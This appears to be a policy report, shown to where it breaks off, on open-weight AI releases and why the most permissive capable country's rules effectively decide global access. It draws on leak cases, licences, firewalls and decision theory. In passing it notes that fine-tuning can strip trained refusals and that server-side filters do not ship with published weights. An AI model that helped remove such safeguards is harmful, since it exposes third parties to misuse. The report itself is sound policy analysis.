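# Open-weight AI release and the worldwide reach of the most permissive country's rules

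## What it means to publish a model's weights

An open-weight model is an AI model with weights, the numbers it learns in training, that anyone can download. Companies in China, France and the United States publish such models, which other people copy, adapt and build products on. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Whether to publish a weak model's weights is a commercial choice, but it becomes a matter for law when a model is strong enough to help with something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems or making a pathogen, because a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

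### Weights, and what it takes to run them

To run a language model, software converts the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the model's weights in one layer after another, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The weights are numbers that start out random. Training changes them in a very large number of small steps until the predictions fit the training text. Further training, called post-training, adjusts the same weights so that the model follows instructions, writes working code or refuses certain requests.

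Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone who downloads the finished weights pays only to run the model, which requires suitable software (free programs such as vLLM will do) and enough hardware.

Memory is usually the tightest constraint. A weight takes two bytes at 16-bit precision and one byte at 8-bit precision. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion weights, so it takes up 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and 405 at 8-bit. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for the 8-bit version at eight Nvidia H100 processors. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000 at the time, so the eight together cost about $200,000, not including a server.

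The strongest open-weight models of 2026 are several times larger. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to about four bits per weight, the download is roughly 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. The model consists largely of 896 sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only 16 of them for each fragment of text. This saves computation, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next fragment may need different ones. The American chip maker AMD (2026) ran K3 on eight of its MI355X processors, in a set-up not intended for peak performance. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors.

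Hardly anyone owns such a machine, but plenty of firms can rent one by the hour, and individuals can use K3 through companies that host it. Smaller models need less hardware, and Solaiman and colleagues note that a version of DeepSeek's R1 model with 8 billion weights runs on a personal computer. Most downloads are of even smaller models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files. Among all downloads to date where the model's size is known, 83% are of models with under a billion weights and 1% are of models with over 100 billion. A dispute about the release of strong models therefore concerns a small share of downloads, many of which presumably go to organisations that have a data centre or can afford to rent part of one.

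### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

People often call these models open source, but the term usually overstates what they get. Source code is the text a programmer writes, and others can use it to see how a program works, correct it and rebuild it. Weights cannot be read this way, and rebuilding the model requires the training code and training data, which developers seldom publish in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of the data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. A public consortium in Switzerland did publish weights, data and training code together, which Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes as unusual.

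Licences differ too. An open-source licence lets anyone use the software for any purpose. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) begins similarly, by granting permission "free of charge, to any person". The licence for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro also allows use, modification and redistribution, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two commercial conditions. A company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

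Such terms may have little binding force. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models even though the licence forbade it. They conclude that the practical availability of the weights is a more pressing concern than the licence text.

The missing training data are a real loss for scientific transparency but matter much less for control, because a person with the weights can run the model and fine-tune it without ever seeing those data. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost.

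### What the developer gives up

Users of a closed model send their requests to servers run by the developer or a partner, and receive only the answers. They do this through a chat page or an API, which lets one program call another. Either way, the developer can read the traffic to look for misuse. It can also limit each customer's usage, check customers' identities, and block an account at any time. If somebody finds a way around the model's refusals, the developer can change the model or add a filter, and every user gets the new version immediately.

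A company that serves a closed model can withdraw it altogether. On 12 June 2026, a US government export order required the American company Anthropic to stop serving its closed model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no good way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everybody, Americans included. According to the Japanese technology site @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), Mozilla's report uses the episode as an argument for open models, because customers lost the service without notice and nobody could have cut off a model running on their own machines. A regulator can take the same episode as proof that a government can stop a closed model within its reach by giving an order to one company.

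Once the weights are published, the developer loses each of these powers over the copies. It does not see what people type into a model on their own hardware, and it has no accounts to suspend. It can post a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues stress, it cannot make anyone install it. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users but does little to stop determined ones, who can look for a copy elsewhere. If another company runs the model for paying customers, that company can monitor and block them, but may not do so.

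Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate filters that run on the developer's servers, so they aren't included when someone downloads the weights. When the French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the autumn of 2026, it warned that teams hosting the model must supply their own protections. Other safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, which remain in the downloaded model. Mistral claims an average refusal rate of 96.6% on harmful requests, which it says is the highest of any open model, according to the Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). That figure applies to the model as released, and fine-tuning can undo trained refusals, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting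 it to a harmless task.

A developer can influence how a published model is used mostly through what it does before release. It can test the model, open it to users in stages, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that fine-tuners have less to bring out. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may reduce some of the model's useful abilities. They also list how well all these techniques work in practice as one of the main gaps in the evidence.

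### One model from training to use

A single model can pass through many hands and legal systems, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Moonshot made it by post-training Kimi K3 further, with much more computing power than before, on tasks from hundreds of fields. Moonshot is in Beijing, so Chinese law governs this stage. China's rules on generative AI services, in force since 2023, cover both open and closed models. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the government can limit open releases whenever it wants. In mid-2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on the most advanced models with several developers, but it was unclear whether any would take effect.

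As a precaution, Moonshot cut data related to hacking during training, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. By Moonshot's figures, the final model solves 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The reduction is modest, and it does not affect Kimi K3, whose weights had been public since July.

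Moonshot AI opened K3.1 Pro to users through its apps and API on 23 October 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days the model was in effect closed. Moonshot could have monitored its users, changed the model or cancelled the release, and Chinese officials could have told it to do any of these.

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. Hugging Face is an American company headquartered in New York, so American law now reached the host of a Chinese model. Beijing could still order Moonshot to delete the files from its page, and Washington could order Hugging Face to delete them, but neither order would affect copies that people had already saved. Transpacifica makes this point about Chinese policy in general, saying that firms might take down a released model to comply formally, with no practical effect.

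Once the weights are published, anyone who downloads them is usually subject to the law of the place where they live or keep their servers. A firm in São Paulo that runs its copy on rented machines in Singapore is subject to the laws of Brazil and Singapore. It needs nothing more from Moonshot and has no reason to tell the company what it is doing. The weights can be downloaded across borders as easily as any other file.

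Modification adds more developers to the chain. K3.1 Pro is too recent for a count of its variants, but developers have built more than 170,000 on Qwen, an earlier Chinese model family from Alibaba. 华尔街见闻 reported from Hugging Face's data that most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were modified Chinese models. The Americans had fine-tuned them, compressed them, converted them to another format or fitted them to particular chips. Chinese law governed the training of those models, while American law governs the people who reworked them. Someone in a third country can then download the American version and modify it again under that country's law.

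The last stage is use, and even the hardware for it can come from either China or the United States. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, announced that its Ascend processors can run K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The American company AMD had supported the model's predecessor from the day of release. If a user breaks into a hospital's network with the model's help, police in the user's country or the hospital's may have a case against that person, but they cannot turn the model off.

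### Who publishes the strongest models

In late 2026 most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 1 September closed models held the first four places on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of AI models, and open models held the next four, according to Mozilla's report. Tech.eu's summary of that report names Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among the open leaders. DeepSeek is also among them. At the end of November, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models still held most of the top places for popularity on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's autumn report put the leading open models two to five months behind closed ones with similar scores, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

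The ranking of the top open-weight models changes from month to month and rests partly on the companies' own tests. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mistral claimed first place among open-weight models on the same test for Large 4, which has a trillion weights, but that was days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. Large 4 still makes France a serious source of open-weight models again; Mozilla's September report had placed an earlier Mistral model below the leading Chinese models. The largest original American releases in the first seven months of the year were Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion weights, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion. Chinese developers do not publish all their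 models either. In the spring Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time, apparently for business reasons.

Strong open-weight models come from companies under at least three governments, each with its own industrial and political reasons to favour release. This report examines the claim that if any country able to produce a strong model lets its developers publish the weights, people in every other country can obtain and run that model, whatever their own governments have decided about release. The loosest release rule among the countries able to produce strong models would then be the effective rule for all of them.

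## The argument that the most permissive country decides for all

The argument has four premises.

1. Anyone can copy published weights to any country.
2. Nobody can recall the copies.
3. At least one capable jurisdiction permits release, and a developer there is willing to publish. A capable jurisdiction is a country or bloc under whose law at least one developer can produce a model strong enough to matter for the risk in question.
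4. People who use the model can cause harm across borders.

If all four premises hold, a country's strict release rule does not keep the model from its residents or anyone else, and the country remains exposed to whatever people do with the model. The argument needs the premise about cross-border harm because if a model could hurt only people in the country that allowed its release, other governments could leave the decision to that country. Hacking does cross borders. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, as Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

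The conclusion concerns only whether people can get the model at all, so strict rules can still delay access. If the country with the best developers forbids release, everyone else waits until developers in another country catch up, and a delay of some months may be worthwhile.

### Which premise each objection attacks

One objection to the claim that anyone can copy the weights to any country is that a government could block the sites that offer them. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), noted that a country banning open weights while others allow them would have to block such sites, because developers usually publish online. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points to another limit, which is that a model as large as Kimi K3 needs substantial hardware, though renting the hardware gets around much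 of this problem.

Few people dispute that model weights cannot be recalled once copies are released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) states without qualification that the open release of weights is irreversible. People disagree about how much control remains afterwards. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

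The argument assumes that some capable jurisdiction permits release, which is true now but could change. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the assumption depends largely on Beijing's policy. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China has not yet settled the balance between development and security. Some observers took Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for openness in AI as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster notes that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Chinese regulations give development and security equal weight.

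A further objection is that the person who misuses a model causes the harm, so the law should deal with that person and leave publication alone. Another is that a release adds little danger if attackers already have tools of similar strength. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, combines the two. It proposes that governments block a release only if the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. To meet the second condition, a restriction "should not merely shift access to another country or distribution channel."

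That condition uses the permissive-country argument as a reason not to restrict. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly warns that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. But "one country cannot prevent this alone" does not imply that no country should try. An advocate of restriction can accept the whole argument and conclude that the capable countries need a common rule. The argument supports leaving release unrestricted only if such a rule is unattainable or its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

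### A permissive country with nothing to publish

People often shorten the argument to "the most permissive country sets the rule", which is wrong if taken literally. A country with no release rule and no capable developer sets nothing. For each country there are three limits to consider: the strongest model its developers can build (b), the strongest its law permits them to publish (p) and the strongest they are willing to publish (w). The lowest of these is what the country contributes. The strongest open-weight model available to the world, M, is the highest contribution of any country:

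M = max over all countries of min(b, p, w)

Suppose developers in country A can build a model of strength 10, but the law lets them publish only up to 4. Developers in country B can build up to 7 and those in country C up to 2, and neither country restricts publication. If all developers publish the strongest models they legally can, the world's strongest open model has strength 7. Country C's law is as permissive as B's but doesn't affect this result, and country A could tighten its limit from 4 to zero without changing it. If B sets a limit of 5, the maximum falls to 5. If B's developers instead choose to publish nothing above 3, the maximum is set by A's limit of 4, even though A has the strictest law.

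Country C's rules would matter if developers or weights could move there. A company could open a laboratory in C, but it would need staff and computing power, and the company's home government might object to the transfer. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and publish them from C. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

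A country can also lose capability because of decisions made abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers providers outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot's major releases have so far come about six months apart, but people familiar with the company expect gaps of a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Other developers are less exposed. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its processors, and that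 2027 will be critical in finding out whether those can sustain long training runs. As Commey observes, chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

Even where a country permits open-weight release, companies may withhold a model's weights or reduce its abilities first. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. Neither company was under a published prohibition, but both acted after China's Ministry of Commerce had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and possibly restricting the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. It is hard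 to say how far the companies acted out of their own caution and how far they were anticipating the rules.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing model weights, users worldwide would turn to the next strongest source, perhaps Mistral in France or one of the American firms. The effect would depend on how far behind that source was.

### The unilateralist's curse

A government may permit a release that does more harm than good because it misjudges the effects, and the more governments there are that can each permit a release, the more likely it is that one of them will make this mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider agents who all want the common good and can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some error and acts if the estimate is positive.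 The most optimistic agent therefore determines whether the action is taken, even if the group's average estimate is quite accurate.

One of their examples is the landowner Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Nobody could recall them, just as nobody can recall a published model once it has been copied.

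Suppose that publishing a certain AI model has a true value of −1 for the world, in arbitrary units, and that any one of five countries can permit it. Each country's estimate equals −1 plus an independent, normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A country wrongly approves if its error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The probability that all five refuse is 0.841 to the fifth power, or about 42%. That leaves a 58% chance that at least one approves, which is enough for the model to be published. With ten countries, the chance rises to 82%. If the five countries instead held a binding majority vote, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the probability would drop to 3%.

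These figures assume that the countries err independently. In practice their officials read the same test results and listen to some of the same experts, so they will tend to be wrong together. The table gives the probability of a mistaken release for different degrees of correlation between any two countries' errors.

| Approval needed for release | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
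|---|---|---|---|
| One particular country | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| Any one of ten | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 11% | 16% |

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when countries' judgments are correlated, because five countries with similar opinions offer fewer independent chances of a mistake. Voting also adds little as a remedy when the voters share their errors. If all the countries make the same error, they are in effect one judge, and neither their number nor the voting rule matters.

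A bias shared by all five countries is worse. If they overrate the release by 1 on average, each is as likely to approve it as to refuse, at least one approves 97% of the time, and a majority approves half the time. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) treat such optimism as a separate problem, since it would mislead a country even if it were the only one deciding.

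The size of the error relative to the harm also matters. If the true value were −3 and the standard deviation still 1, there would be a less than 1% chance that any of the five would approve. Countries seldom disagree about a plainly terrible idea, so the curse is a problem for releases that are mildly bad, or very bad but hard to assess. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) says rare disasters are hard to assess because there are few past cases to learn from, and assessments differ widely. He argues that ordinary institutions, such as drug trials and treaty negotiations, limit the curse in much of life, but that it remains dangerous where they are missing. He thinks future AI is such a case on every ground he lists, because it is a new technology, is thinly regulated, and has a small chance of an extreme outcome.

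A thoughtful government could correct for the curse by itself by considering what its own approval implies, given that its decision matters only if every other country has refused. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with two such agents, each should act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that fully rational agents would not consistently follow their own impressions. In its example, fifteen agents each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and an agent with a favourable impression should act with a probability of only about 15%.

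Governments are unlikely to do that calculation, but they can use a cruder version. A country that sees the other capable countries refuse a release can take the refusals as evidence that it is dangerous. The refusals are weaker evidence if they reflect commercial interests or a general dislike of the technology rather than judgements about danger.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people defer to existing laws, which usually assign a decision to somebody. They add that for matters with an international dimension, deferring to national law only creates "a new unilateralist situation between nations", in which the nation most favourable to an action is the most likely to allow it. A strict country's laws can stop a reckless company there, but not a similar company in a permissive country.

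### Weakest-link goods

The curse is a theory about mistakes, but the outcome would depend on the least strict country even if nobody made any. Economists describe this kind of dependence in their work on public goods, which benefit everyone once they exist, with no one's share reducing anyone else's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists usually took the amount of a public good to be the sum of individual contributions, and added two other cases. The amount of a weakest-link good equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, while the amount of a best-shot good equals the largest.

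Restraint in publishing dangerous models is a weakest-link good among the jurisdictions able to build them. If five jurisdictions can build such models, strict rules in four give no protection when the fifth lets its developers publish. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, applied the idea to relations between states, describing goods that depend on "the states that contribute the least". Anomaly's review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?* (2009), gives the example of polio, which is eradicated only when every country has eliminated it.

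Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and undersupply best-shot goods more. Someone who shirks on a weakest-link good lowers the amount for everybody, themselves included, so they gain little by leaving the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found strong support for it.

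That reasoning assumes each party wants the good, which is a safe assumption for polio. A country that fails to eradicate polio usually lacks money or a functioning state, and richer countries have an interest in helping. A capable country that permits a risky release has both, but its government may gain from the release or may not believe that restraint is a good at all. Anomaly makes a related criticism of Barrett, who in places treats international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods. Anomaly argues that people disagree about whether those bans would be desirable, and that the public-goods framework is useful when nearly everyone can see that an outcome is beneficial. Withholding weights that would let anyone make a pathogen might pass that test, but withholding a strong programming model probably would not. A common release rule has features of both weakest-link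 problems and agreements on what states ought not to do, which Barrett discusses in separate chapters.

### Misjudgement, private gain and competition

A country may permit a harmful release because it misjudges the release's value, or because it receives the gain while sharing the harm with other countries. Suppose again that there are five capable countries. A release brings 1 unit of gain to the country that permits it and does 2 units of harm, spread evenly, so each country bears 0.4. The total value is −1, as in the earlier example, but the permitting country has a net gain of 0.6. Its government could therefore permit the release even if it knew all these figures exactly.

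Commey describes the same problem for a company. In his model, a laboratory maximises its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm it has to pay for. When liability is weak, χ is close to zero, and a laboratory may publish to win users, set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's paid product while third parties suffer the harm from misuse. Conversely, a company that sells access to a closed model earns money from restriction and may favour more of it than is good for the public. An open-weight company's support for openness and a closed company's warnings should both count for little without independent evidence.

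Competitive loosening differs in that every government would prefer that nobody publish. With different figures, a country publishing alone might gain only 0.3 while bearing 0.4 of the harm, so it would rather abstain. But if it expects a rival to publish a similar model, it will bear the 0.4 in any case, and by publishing too it can win back, say, 0.2 in business, leaving it at −0.2 instead of −0.4. If two countries each expect the other to publish, both do, and both are worse off than if neither had. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes export controls failing in this way when states compete by loosening their own standards.

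The remedy depends on why a government is permissive. Evidence of danger, shared in time, can change the mind of a government that has misjudged the risk. It will do little to sway one that profits from the release, which needs to face some of the consequences or receive something in exchange for restraint. A government that loosens its rules because it fears its rivals needs assurance that they will hold back, which agreements and ways of checking them can help provide.

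Real decisions mix these motives. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November 2026 that models' abilities in hacking, and soon in biology, would reach a point where they could do real harm. That sounds like a developer revising its judgement. In the same article by Ding and Anderson, however, the security analyst Charles Li says that Beijing increasingly regards such capabilities as strategic assets, which would make the proposed export ban a matter of national advantage. Both may be true. A rule that China adopts for its own advantage could still keep dangerous weights from the rest of the world.

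### When the release is a good one

Model weights are equally easy to copy whether they are beneficial or dangerous. If a release is beneficial, one permissive country can give the benefit to everybody, including people whose own governments would not have allowed it. In Hirshleifer's terms, a useful open model is a best-shot good, like the asteroid defence in Anomaly's review, because one country's success is enough for all.

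According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 is a release of this kind, and its code and training data are also public. Users agree to an acceptable-use policy before they download it. People elsewhere can use such a model while keeping sensitive data on their own machines. They can also adapt it to a language that commercial developers neglect, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a benefit of open weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open weights as a strategic hedge for states that depend on foreign closed models and could lose access to them overnight. It recommends that such states keep copies of the weights, along with the hardware to run them, because the supply of new open models also depends on foreign policy.

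When a release is beneficial, the same arithmetic that produces the curse makes wrong refusals unlikely to block it. If the true value of the release is +1, with the same five countries and the same independent errors, each country has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing. When any one of them can permit the release, it is blocked only if all five refuse, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

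If a treaty instead gives every country a veto, a harmful release of value −1 gets through only once in ten thousand cases, but the five countries block a good one 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic member now decides for all. Their real-world example is the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union repeatedly used its veto in the early years to keep new members out. Armstrong accordingly advises a country that can block something alone to raise its estimate of the benefit.

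If good and bad releases are equally common and each country misjudges either kind 16% of the time, a majority vote gets either kind wrong 3% of the time. It gives better results than letting every country veto a release, unless the typical harm from a bad release is more than about eighteen times the typical benefit from a good one. That would be an odd assumption for most models, but not for one that could help start a pandemic. A veto makes sense for such a model, even though it will sometimes block something useful.

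Some would say that the world needs more unilateral action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that position in its title, and Bostrom and colleagues consider it at length. Dissidents and inventors have often been right when most of their contemporaries disagreed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The reply is that people remember successes better than failures, and that older societies were so deferential that more independence did them good. It is doubtful that AI developers are too deferential.

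A vote among capable countries would also exclude nearly everyone affected by the result. Bostrom and colleagues note that such a vote can be skewed by excluding those who could have developed the ability to act but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. The vote would also exclude countries that cannot build strong models and depend on open weights to get them, and these countries might well favor release.

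## Whether published weights can be kept inside a border

A developer or government can try to keep published weights out of a country in four ways. The hosting site can refuse downloads from certain places, the developer can check who is asking, the licence can exclude a territory, or a government can block the site for everyone in the country. Each measure deters some people, but anyone who downloads the weights has the whole model and can pass it on, unlike a user of an online service.

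### How long a copy takes

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes. It takes about three and a half hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a day and a half at 100 megabits per second, and about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit link between data centres. The file also fits on a portable drive that a traveller can carry across a border.

If everyone who has K3 sends it to one new person every three and a half hours, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, or 35 hours. The file-sharing system BitTorrent is faster, because people who are still downloading send one another the pieces they already have. No central server needs to hold the file, so a court cannot stop the sharing with an order to one company.

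Weights stay inside a border only if every recipient keeps them there. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of passing the weights to the public, the chance of at least one leak is 5% with ten recipients, 39% with a hundred and over 99% with a thousand. The 0.5% is invented, but the calculation shows why a developer might safely share weights with a few trusted partners and still be unable to confine a public release to one country.

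### Identity checks and the LLaMA leak

Meta tried to limit access to its four original LLaMA models, which range from 7 to 65 billion weights. On 24 February 2023 it offered them to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, who needed case-by-case approval and had to accept a noncommercial research licence. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package on the anonymous message board 4chan. At 16-bit precision the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which takes roughly half an hour to download at 1 gigabit per second.

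Users soon put copies on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes one, in which Meta claimed that a copy on GitHub infringed its copyright, and that page went offline. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users against uploading the weights. Neither the requests nor the warning removed copies from people's own machines.

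In a June letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that the model was now available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They considered the leak predictable, and asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the copies. Meta had told Vice in March that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its approach still balanced responsibility and openness.

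Stricter checks might have delayed the leak. For example, a developer could give each recipient a slightly different copy to identify whose copy was leaked. The risk of being sued would deter some people from leaking the weights, but a successful lawsuit would not undo a leak.

### Location blocks, licences and Meta's exclusion of the EU

To block downloads by location, a site looks up each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, in a table that matches addresses to countries. It then refuses visitors from blocked countries. This stops people who are only mildly curious about the model. Someone more determined can use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in another country, or download the file to a rented server abroad and copy it home.

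Meta combined a regional download block with a licence restriction. In mid-2024 it announced that it would not release its upcoming model for text, images, sound and video in the European Union. Its spokesperson blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. The use policy for Llama 3.2, released that autumn, withholds rights in the multimodal models (those that take images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4 in 2025, when it mattered more because the first two models, Scout and Maverick, were both multimodal. Everyone else could download them from Meta's site or Hugging Face, The Decoder reported.

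The Hugging Face pages for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models carried a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU, according to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. The block and the licence did not cover the same people. Under Meta's guidance, someone who lives in the EU but works directly for a company based elsewhere may use the models for that job, though not for private purposes. An IP block would therefore stop an American firm's employee who works from home in Paris, even though she may use the model for her job, and would let through a Parisian on holiday in New York who has no such right.

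Copies on other pages were a larger gap. The Llama 3.2 licence allows people to redistribute the models if they include an attribution notice and follow the use policy, so somebody outside the EU could republish a multimodal model on their own Hugging Face page. The EU block is set separately for each page, as a test page by Hugging Face employee CharlieBoyer illustrates, so Meta's choice for its own pages did not automatically apply to anyone else's. At least one third party's page includes Meta's Llama 3.2 policy with the EU clause intact, which suggests that people did republish models from the family. The clause is in a text file and does not itself stop a download. It is unknown how many people in the EU obtained the excluded models through such copies.

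The exclusion probably affected companies most. A European bank or carmaker with a legal department will not build a product on a model it has no right to use, even if its engineers could easily download the files, though both versions of the policy let people in the EU use products that others have built on the models. Deterring companies may have been enough for Meta, which wanted to avoid regulatory trouble. The same clause would do little for a government worried about misuse, because someone planning a crime with a model is unlikely to respect its licence.

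A licence also contains a territorial clause only if the developer wants one. The MIT licence, a very permissive software licence that several Chinese developers use, has no territorial limit. Z.ai (Zhipu) advertised this when it released GLM-5.2 under the licence in June 2026. The model's description, reproduced on Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*, includes the phrase "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

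### National firewalls and China's block on Hugging Face

A government can order internet providers to block a hosting site nationwide, even if the site or the developer objects. China has the best-known system for doing this, and people in mainland China have been unable to open Hugging Face on an ordinary connection since 2023.

China's block on Hugging Face has not cut Chinese developers off from the models hosted there. Mirror sites copy the files to servers that people in China can reach, Alibaba's ModelScope platform hosts many of the same models, and some users connect through a VPN. Chinese companies still publish on Hugging Face for the rest of the world, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The block makes some downloads slower and more awkward, and presumably helps the domestic platforms.

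This is weak evidence about what a firewall could achieve, because the block covers a whole site, including its datasets and discussion pages, and Chinese authorities have tolerated other ways of getting the models. To keep a particular model out, a government would also have to block the mirrors, foreign file-storage services and most VPNs. Encryption hides the contents of a transfer, so the network operator may see only that someone has moved a very large file, as film studios and hospitals do every day. Blocking transfers by size would disrupt their work too, and would not stop people from posting the weights on a drive.

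Even a perfect firewall would only keep the model from people inside the country, and attackers abroad could still use the model against them. A country that cares mainly about how its own residents use a model, perhaps because it censors political speech, may find an imperfect firewall worthwhile. A country that fears foreign hackers would have to stop the weights from leaving the country where the developer publishes them, and a single upload abroad would defeat that.

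### The fence around Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments have much more control over a closed model, though the American order of June 2026 showed that this control can be crude. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

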